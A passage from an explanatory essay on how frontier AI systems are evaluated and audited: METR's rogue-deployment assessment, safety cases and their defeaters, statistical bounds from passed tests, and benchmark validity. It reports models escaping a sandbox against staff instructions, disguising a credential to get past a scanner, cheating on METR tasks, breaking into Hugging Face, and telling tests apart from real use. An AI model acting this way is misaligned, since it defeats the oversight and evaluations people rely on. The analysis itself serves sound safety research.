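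Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw "chain of thought", the working text a model produces on the way to an answer. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR also drew on its own tests, published research and the results of an exercise in which one of its red-teamers had worked inside Anthropic. It then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential facts it could disclose, and wrote the public report.

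METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security measures. It expected the robustness of possible rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

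The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy in response. But they could redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It admitted that this was a subjective judgement and that it had removed some interesting supporting details without indicating where.

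METR was also unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its confidential information.

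A government that wants to know whether internal AI use is becoming dangerous across the industry can get an informed judgement from METR's pilot that it could hardly have formed from public sources. The pilot gives almost no help to a bank choosing between two of the four developers, because METR avoided comparing them. It had the company-wide scope that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes for AAL-2, but it covered only four weeks, and much of its information about monitoring came from the companies themselves.

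### What a reader can infer from a favourable report

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a sound finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. An auditor may have examined the flagship product while a riskier model ran elsewhere. The product may have been safe until somebody relaxed a filter or connected a new tool. Combining components can also create dangers that none of them poses alone. A company may also guard its public product well but store the model carelessly, so that a thief could run it without any safeguards.

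Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 developers have a serious fault in their main product, and another 10 have one elsewhere, such as in an internal tool. An auditor who examines only the main products finds 8 of the first 10 faults and raises no false alarms. Of the 92 developers with favourable reports, 2 have a faulty product and 10 have a fault elsewhere. For a customer, the chance of a fault in the product has dropped from 10% to about 2%, which is real assurance. The same report gives less assurance to someone worried about the company as a whole, for whom the chance of a fault has dropped only from 20% to about 13%.

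If the 8 developers with bad results can withdraw silently, a favourable report on one of the others still means what it did before. But outsiders can no longer tell those 8 from developers that never volunteered, so they lose the warnings, which may have been the most valuable results. In METR's pilot, four companies completed the process, and outsiders cannot know whether a fifth started and withdrew.

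METR's later reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company assessed the dangers of its own models, show how much readers depend on a review's statement of scope. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. They checked the company's account but did not examine the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

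METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different section of the same document. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A summary that reported only the agreement would be accurate, but it would omit the finding that matters most to anyone thinking about the next model. The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date to which its main conclusion applies.

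Readers may also be unable to see some of the most important evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the published version of its wider assessment of Anthropic left out some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Disclosing the omission is better than not mentioning it, because readers know that something important is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what it was.

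Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, raises a deeper objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is valuable for third parties to aim to verify commitments and audit compliance, but worries that people are talking about this before the science can support it. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on a published test may only mean that the model learned to game it during training.

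Her objection is central to the comparison with accounting, because an accountant needs suitable criteria before starting work. Brundage and colleagues accept that no agreed and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI, so for now METR's reports are closer to the opinion of a well-informed expert than to an audit opinion. The reports are still useful, because insurers and ministers have to make decisions anyway and would otherwise depend on the developer's word. But they have to rely more on METR's competence and honesty than on a standard that a second evaluator could apply to the same facts.

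Brundage and colleagues mainly want to give auditors deeper private access. Cotra wants more of the evidence made public so that other researchers can test METR's reasoning as well as the developer's. Publishing more evidence would do more to produce shared standards, but the need for secrecy that made auditors necessary also limits how much can be published.

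## The case for evaluation as a test of specific claims

People who value evaluation mainly as a test of claims share Cotra's complaint that companies rarely say anything definite enough to check, and think this is the first thing to fix. No test can answer "Is this model safe?", because the question leaves open who might be harmed, what they are using the model for, and how much risk is acceptable. Two competent evaluators could read the same transcripts and disagree without either having made a mistake. They may also struggle to answer "Does the version on a bank's help line refuse at least 99 in 100 harmful requests?", but that question has an answer, and they can agree on what would prove the developer wrong.

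A definite claim also divides the work sensibly between developer and evaluator. The developer knows the system best, so it states what the system does and where its abilities or safeguards stop. The evaluator then only has to check whether the statement is true, which is much easier than working out from scratch what safety requires. If the statement is false, the developer is on record as having made it.

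### Claims and criteria

The NTIA phrased the question for this kind of evaluation as "Is the AI system performing as claimed with the stated limitations?" The limitations matter as much as the claim. A harmful answer in Welsh does not disprove a developer's claim that its safeguards work in English.

The agency contrasted this with applying criteria that don't depend on the developer's claims. Such an evaluation can be narrow, covering only a system's accuracy, for example, or whether it discriminates unlawfully. It can also be broader, examining how the company governs its systems or even trying to cover every risk the company has identified. Suppose the maker of hiring software claims that its rankings agree with those of experienced recruiters nine times out of ten. An evaluator validating the claim would compare the two sets of rankings. An evaluator applying discrimination law would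 compare how often the software selects men and women. If the recruiters were biased, the software could pass the first evaluation and fail the second.

The NTIA thought that validating a claim was more likely to produce a yes-or-no finding than evaluating a system against independent criteria. This is plausible because a good claim includes its own pass mark, such as nine times out of ten. With independent criteria, someone else has to choose what to measure and what level is acceptable. The agency noted that what counts as problematic discrimination is a normative question that depends on the law and norms of each field. It also expected that evaluators would sometimes have to start before anyone had agreed on standards, and then earn trust through the quality of their own criteria and methods.

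The agency's other reason was that US federal and state consumer-protection laws often already provide remedies against false commercial claims, so a regulator could act on a false claim without waiting for a law that defines safe AI. But both advantages depend on the claim being definite. No evaluator could give a yes-or-no finding on a company's claim that it "builds AI responsibly".

### Verifiable claims

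Four years before the NTIA's report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) examined how far AI developers make verifiable claims about their systems and how well other people can assess them. Both are necessary, because a developer can publish a precise figure that nobody outside the company can check, and an outsider with excellent access may find that the company never made a claim definite enough to check.

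The 2020 report surveyed mechanisms for demonstrating claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. It described trust as something a developer earns by providing evidence for its claims, and called a developer trustworthy if it routinely provides enough. A reader can therefore judge a developer on its record without guessing at its motives. The report added that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, and that the existence and enforcement of relevant laws also matter greatly.

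Jasmine Wang, who co-authored the report while an intern at OpenAI, later co-led the company's programme on safety cases, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni after OpenAI dismissed all three in 2026. A safety case goes further than a verifiable claim because the developer must present its evidence and explain why it supports the claim.

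### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice of writing safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, from which it spread to other dangerous industries. The paper also stresses that the developer has to keep the argument up to date throughout the system's life, including after it goes into use.

Safety cases commonly separate claims, arguments and evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this method with the claim that a model cannot give meaningful help to people planning cyberattacks. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the developer keeps breaking it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a piece of evidence to support it. The arguments are the inferences that connect evidence to claims, and narrower claims to broader ones. Excellent test scores alone are not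 a safety case, because a reader would still have to guess why they give reason to expect the system to be safe in use.

The cyberattack example is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not do the harm even if somebody wanted it to. Such arguments are attractive because they don't depend on safeguards working, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will no longer be able to make them as models become more capable. Developers will then have to argue that their safeguards work, which is harder because people will be trying to get past them.

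That paper also accepts that developers can rarely prove a safety claim with certainty. Instead they look for defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. A developer that lists the defeaters and answers each one gives readers a much better idea of how far to trust the conclusion.

### A worked claim

In the invented test of 300 harmful requests, the model gave no harmful answers. Suppose the developer claims that fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests in actual use will get a harmful answer.

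The test is just large enough to support this claim. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100, the chance of getting 300 harmless answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A perfect score would be surprising if the claim were false, and 299 requests would have been enough to meet the usual 5% threshold. If the model had given one harmful answer, the chance of a result at least that good at the same true rate would be about 20%, and the developer would need 473 requests with no more than one harmful answer to make the same claim.

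But this calculation deals only with luck. It treats the test as a random sample of the harmful requests that people will really make, perfectly graded. To get from the test result to the claim, the developer needs at least five further sub-claims, and each has its own defeaters:

| Sub-claim | One possible defeater | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble real ones | Real users work up to a harmful request over a long conversation, but every test request was a single message | A comparison with a sample of real conversations |
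| The grading is right | The automatic grader passed answers that began with a refusal and then gave the instructions anyway | Experts regrade a sample without seeing the first grade |
| The tested system is the deployed one | The developer tested the model with a filter that the bank's version lacks | A record showing that the two configurations match |
| The testers tried hard enough | The testers used one wording for each request, and a specialist finds a rewording that works within a day | Results from skilled testers with ample time |
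| Nothing has changed since the test | A new trick for getting past the safeguards has spread online | Repeated tests that include the latest tricks |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts defeaters by what they attack. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The grading fault is one, because some of the 300 answers graded harmless were not. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. The long conversations are one, because even if all 300 results are correct, they don't show how the model behaves in the kind of conversation people actually have. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim directly. If the bank's logs showed that 2 in 100 harmful requests got harmful answers, that would be evidence against the developer's claim even if nobody could find anything wrong with the test.

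Some defeaters are much easier to repair than others. Suppose the grader misses 30% of harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 100, the chance of an apparently perfect score rises from 4.9% to about 12%, which is too high to support the claim. The developer could fix this by improving the grader or extending the test to 427 requests. But testing thousands more single messages would not reveal failures in long conversations. If long conversations made up a fifth of real harmful requests, and the model gave harmful answers to 6% of them, the overall rate would be at least 1.2% even if the model never failed on single messages.

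*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real defeater of this sort. OpenAI had begun limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods, and the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. Those tests were a poor guide to how the model would behave on long tasks, whatever they had shown about shorter ones. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and added monitoring of the model's work over a whole task before restoring limited access.

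If the doubts are independent, a reader who is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims can be only about 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵). The claim itself could still be true if one sub-claim were false, but the test would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

An unanswered defeater does not necessarily invalidate a whole safety case, however. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a long table of defeaters for a worked case and leaves some open to show where the case needs more evidence or argument. Many would invalidate the case if it rested only on the model's inability to do harm, but they matter less because it also relies heavily on controls that would limit the damage. The bank could benefit similarly from a separate filter. If the model failed on 5% of harmful requests and the filter caught nine in ten of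 its harmful answers, users would receive harmful answers to only 0.5% of those requests. But this works only if the filter catches the kinds of harmful answer the model actually gives. The table includes a similar warning that two claims rest on the same indirect method of evaluation, so a flaw in the method would weaken both.

One entry in the table shows a limit of the method. The safety case includes the claim that all remaining risks have been identified. The defeater is that people who keep working with AI agents may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, and according to the paper, better evidence or arguments cannot solve this. The entry at least shows readers that the problem exists, which a list of test scores would not have revealed.

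### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Developers have mostly discussed safety cases as something to prepare before release. OpenAI has proposed using them earlier, during reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards high-scoring attempts. Models at this stage can run code and use other tools, so they can do damage before they are released.

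The company had already acted on a similar principle that summer, when it held back its largest planned run of this kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Alignment means how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend.

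OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, turned this into a general rule. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally good enough to count as a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

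The case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The company's guidelines suggest different evidence for each:

- For alignment training, staff and AI agents review the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn a high score by cheating. The developer tests the model's behaviour, including under worst-case conditions, and tracks whether it recognises that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that this tracking should have specific levels at which the run cannot go on.
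- For containment, red teams repeatedly attack the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which the model works, using partly trained versions of the model itself. The developer also stores records of everything the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, the developer shows that its system catches known kinds of bad behaviour. If nobody responds to an urgent alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

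The procedure for reviewing the case follows the same thinking as the search for defeaters. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must reply, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check that the case is valid. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

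This is considerably more demanding than publishing a table of scores, and the written dissent is probably its best feature, because it makes somebody responsible for finding faults in the argument. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or their release. The company also hasn't finished deciding how much evidence is enough. A week earlier, it had called for international standards that could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", in a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That call suggests that developers did not yet agree on what good evidence was.

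In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praised the list and said the field would be "miles ahead" if OpenAI fully carried it out. But he doubted that even this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His unease about relying on enumeration is reasonable, because a developer can address every risk on its list and still suffer from one that nobody thought to include. The claim to have identified all remaining risks has the same weakness.

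By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process and a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company had also signed agreements with outside assessors to complement the safety cases, including Apollo Research, which will examine four specific claims about whether models could covertly work against their developer. The November post is OpenAI's own account, though, and saying that a process exists is different from publishing a safety case that others could try to refute.

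### True claims that are beside the point

The obvious objection is that developers choose their own claims, and can choose ones that are true but don't matter much. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers in the worked example is 0.5%, within the 1 in 100 that the developer promised. Somebody who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The claim is reassuring if the danger is a rude reply, but if it is a working recipe for a nerve agent, one success may be enough, and a claim about how likely a determined person is to succeed at all would be more useful.

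A developer can also add so many limitations to a claim that almost nothing could make it false. If the law punishes false claims but not silence, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to say less. Validating claims could then make developers more truthful while leaving the public with less information.

Supporters can reply that someone other than the developer could decide which claims it has to make. PwC's two-step procedure already works this way. An outside standard sets the criteria, but the evaluator still checks a definite statement from management and can find it false. Under this arrangement, validating claims differs much less from applying independent criteria.

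Governments have started to do this in a limited way. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices match legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI still writes the answers but no longer decides alone which questions to address. Its September proposal for international standards is more modest. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), governments would decide whether to adopt the standards, which OpenAI did not intend as a system of licences, compulsory testing or approval for models.

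OpenAI's leaders later proposed shared standards under which a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a set level of capability, as reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first such level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. A developer could not meet them with an unrelated claim, such as one about rude replies. But whoever writes the standard, rather than the evaluator, would have to decide which safeguards are adequate, which is the hard part of judging whether a model is safe. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

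Required claims also need measurements that outsiders can check. OpenAI wants to base the capability levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and has published figures for its own models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. The figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, and InfoCom reports that third parties cannot verify them. A developer could therefore report that its model was still below the level that triggers the requirement, and outsiders could not check whether that was true.

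## The case that a passed test cannot show a system is safe

Sceptics accept that tests find faults but deny that passing one shows much about whether a system is safe. They disagree with people who value evaluation for improvement, assurance or testing claims, all of whom treat a good result as some evidence of safety. Sceptics argue that a single working set of instructions for a nerve agent proves that a model can provide them, but that even after 300 refusals nobody knows how it will respond to the next request.

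Sceptics have several arguments that a passed test cannot show a system is safe, and a good reply to one may not answer the others. The simplest is statistical, and it applies even to a test with no other faults.

### What 300 clean answers rule out

The developer in the last section used 300 clean answers to support a claim about real use. A sceptic would work in the other direction, from the clean result to the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced it. If the true rate is p and the n requests are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

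p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.99%. (For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of requests gives almost the same bound.) At any higher rate, fewer than 1 in 20 such tests would find no harmful answers. The true rate may be zero, but a developer with only this test to go on cannot rule out a rate of about 1%, at which a million harmful requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

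The requests may not be independent, either. Suppose the testers wrote 30 templates and made 10 versions of each by changing a few words. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the other nine, so they add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of requests per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 10 requests per template and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 requests give about as much information as 300 / 5.5 = 55 independent ones. Putting 55 into the first formula raises the bound to about 5%.

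| Correlation within a template | Effective sample | 95% upper bound | Harmful answers in a million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 18,800 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 53,400 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |

The testers cannot calculate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. They have to guess it or estimate it from earlier tests in which the model sometimes failed. The same 300 refusals could therefore support a bound anywhere from 1% to nearly 10%, and a reader who sees only "0 out of 300" cannot tell which.

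Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of the benchmarks measured abilities such as reasoning or writing code, and about 8% concerned alignment, so the figure reflects general practice in the field more than safety testing in particular.

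Very rare failures are even harder to rule out. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a well-trained model may give unsafe answers at rates such as one in a million, which ordinary sampling will not reveal. A test of 300 requests would miss a fault that rare 99.97% of the time, yet a service that received 100 million such requests would give about 100 harmful answers. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean results. A computer can easily send that many requests, but somebody has to make them genuinely different and grade the answers correctly.

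### Tests cover what somebody thought of

The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test, as the long conversations in the last section's example showed.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people already understood the risks being tested. They classed 170, or 81%, as testing only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts for bypassing safeguards. Another 33 searched for new forms of a familiar risk. Five tested for problems that machine-learning researchers had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data. Only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

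These counts probably overstate the neglect, because they cover published benchmarks and leave out the open-ended red-teaming that developers do internally. But red-teamers also have limited time and imagination, and they tend to look for failures like those seen in earlier models.

OpenAI's account of its long-running model, published in July 2026, describes failures that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new model often kept trying. In one internal exercise, staff told it to post its results only to Slack. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and published its work.

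In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it disguised the credential and carried on, and wrote in its working that it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI observed that each step in such a sequence could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

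That is a significant concession from a company that relies on such tests to decide what to release. The post shows that a change in one trait, persistence, was enough to make a set of tests inadequate. It describes only a few incidents and gives no failure rate, so it does not establish how often pre-release tests miss something serious.

### When testers fail to find an ability

Many safety tests measure whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, and developers treat failure as good news. The model may be unable to do the task, or it might have succeeded with clearer instructions, better tools, more attempts or some extra training. Evaluators call their efforts to bring out what a model can do "elicitation", and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

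The way testers prompt a system can make a large difference to the result. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cite results from AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 48–55% of the tasks when testers simply asked, and 73% when they added a general-purpose template for getting round safeguards.

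A test can also miss a dangerous capability because the testers make too few attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 2% of independent attempts. Testers who make 20 attempts have a 67% chance of seeing no successes (0.98²⁰), while an attacker who makes 50 has a 64% chance of at least one. The testers would probably report that the model could not do the task, even though the attacker would probably succeed.

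Readers often cannot judge how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, proposes a reporting standard that covers both the model version and the elicitation method. Developers have had trouble with elicitation too, as Anthropic admitted in 2024.

Sceptics take this argument too far if they always say the testers should have tried harder, because then no result could count as evidence of inability. A fairer standard is whether the testers tried at least as hard as the people the developer is worried about, with some margin for better methods later. A claim that a skilled team with good tools failed to elicit a capability after a month is much more informative than a claim that the model "lacks the capability", although it still goes out of date as techniques improve.

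Some developers no longer treat a failure to find danger as proof of safety, which puts the burden of proof where the sceptics want it, on the claim that a system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

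### Whether the score measures safety

Even if testers try hard and cover every relevant kind of request, their score could still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to measure intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly, and they introduced the term "construct validity" to describe it. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is supposed to measure.

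They found weaknesses at most stages. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

The best-known evidence that safety scores can mislead comes from a study by the Center for AI Safety and several universities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The researchers combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. A correlation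 of 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order, and −1 in opposite orders.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 0.33 |
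| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's mistaken view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

A higher score means a safer model in every row. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed general capability at least as closely as those tests followed each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A developer could train a bigger model and report its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

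A benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which is good for their users. But their higher scores don't show that they are safer overall, because the same models also knew more about biological weapons and agreed more readily with users who were wrong.

The results also depended on how a score was calculated. Ren and colleagues used two standard formulas to measure calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Scores from one formula had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and scores from the other only 0.20, although both formulas are meant to measure the same property.

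In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in tests of AI agents. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and label each record safe or unsafe. Its headline score correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.76), but the share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe barely correlated with it (0.16). Whether R-Judge tracked capability therefore depended on which measure was used.

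A worse problem is that R-Judge's headline score can reward a model for calling every record unsafe. The score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model finds. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. That beat five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent and the program could not.

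The benchmarks also ranked the same models differently. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored best of 18 models on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its main score does not count refusals separately. A model that tries to do harm and fails can therefore look as safe as one that refuses, which might help explain the small model's good score.

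Li, Fung and colleagues compared 12 models on four agent benchmarks and likewise found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Twelve models is a small sample, and small samples can mislead. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks with seven models, but it disappeared with 18. They also ran each model only once per benchmark and describe all their analyses as exploratory, and they rightly say that benchmarks for different behaviours need not agree. Still, the two studies give good reason to distrust any single number presented as an agent's "safety score".

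### One model, three measurements

Scoring decisions can also drastically change a measurement of dangerous ability, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long a person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by having the model attempt more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

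GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
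| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and each way of scoring the cheating is reasonable for some purpose. Cheating should count as failure if the aim is to measure how much honest programming the model can do. If the concern is what the model could achieve by any means, some of the cheating might count as evidence of skill, since hackers also find and exploit weaknesses. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

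METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. That judgement may well have been right, but it was based mostly on evidence outside the test. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so other instructions might have produced different figures.

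### From the test to real use

Even a valid test measures only how a system behaves in that test. Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. Examiners who ban calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on their questions may do badly on the same problems with larger numbers, even though the exam was a good test of the students it was written for.

A system's safety depends heavily on the people who use it and the circumstances in which they do so. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI systems took account of how people and AI interact, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Those shares have probably changed since, but accounting for interaction and context has become harder as developers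 have turned chatbots into agents. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds further sources of variation to the result.

The number of harmful requests a model answers also depends on how often people make them. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of requests about self-harm (97.8%) and requests for hateful or toxic content (95.1%). Adjusting for frequency, they estimated that it would fail to refuse about 10 requests per million queries for self-harm and 70 per million for hateful content. The method assumes that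 real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. It also ignores how much harm each answer does, so the lower estimate for self-harm does not mean that self-harm matters less.

A model's own behavior can also make test results a less reliable guide to how it will act in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

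In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle whether such a model is better behaved or just better at hiding its misbehaviour, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

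### How much the replies rescue

Sceptics already grant that a test can establish danger, and defenders of testing can cite OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to show that such a finding can matter. Defenders can also point out that proof of safety is a very high bar, which nobody applies to bridges or medicines. The important question is whether passing a test makes a serious fault less likely.

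In the invented example from the section on improvement, passing the test reduced the chance of a fault from 10% to 2.3%. The size of that drop depends on the test's power to catch faults, and the sceptics' arguments about coverage, elicitation and validity are reasons to doubt that power. If the test caught only 10% of the faulty models instead of 80%, 90 of the 945 models that passed would be faulty, and the chance of a fault would fall only to 9.5%.

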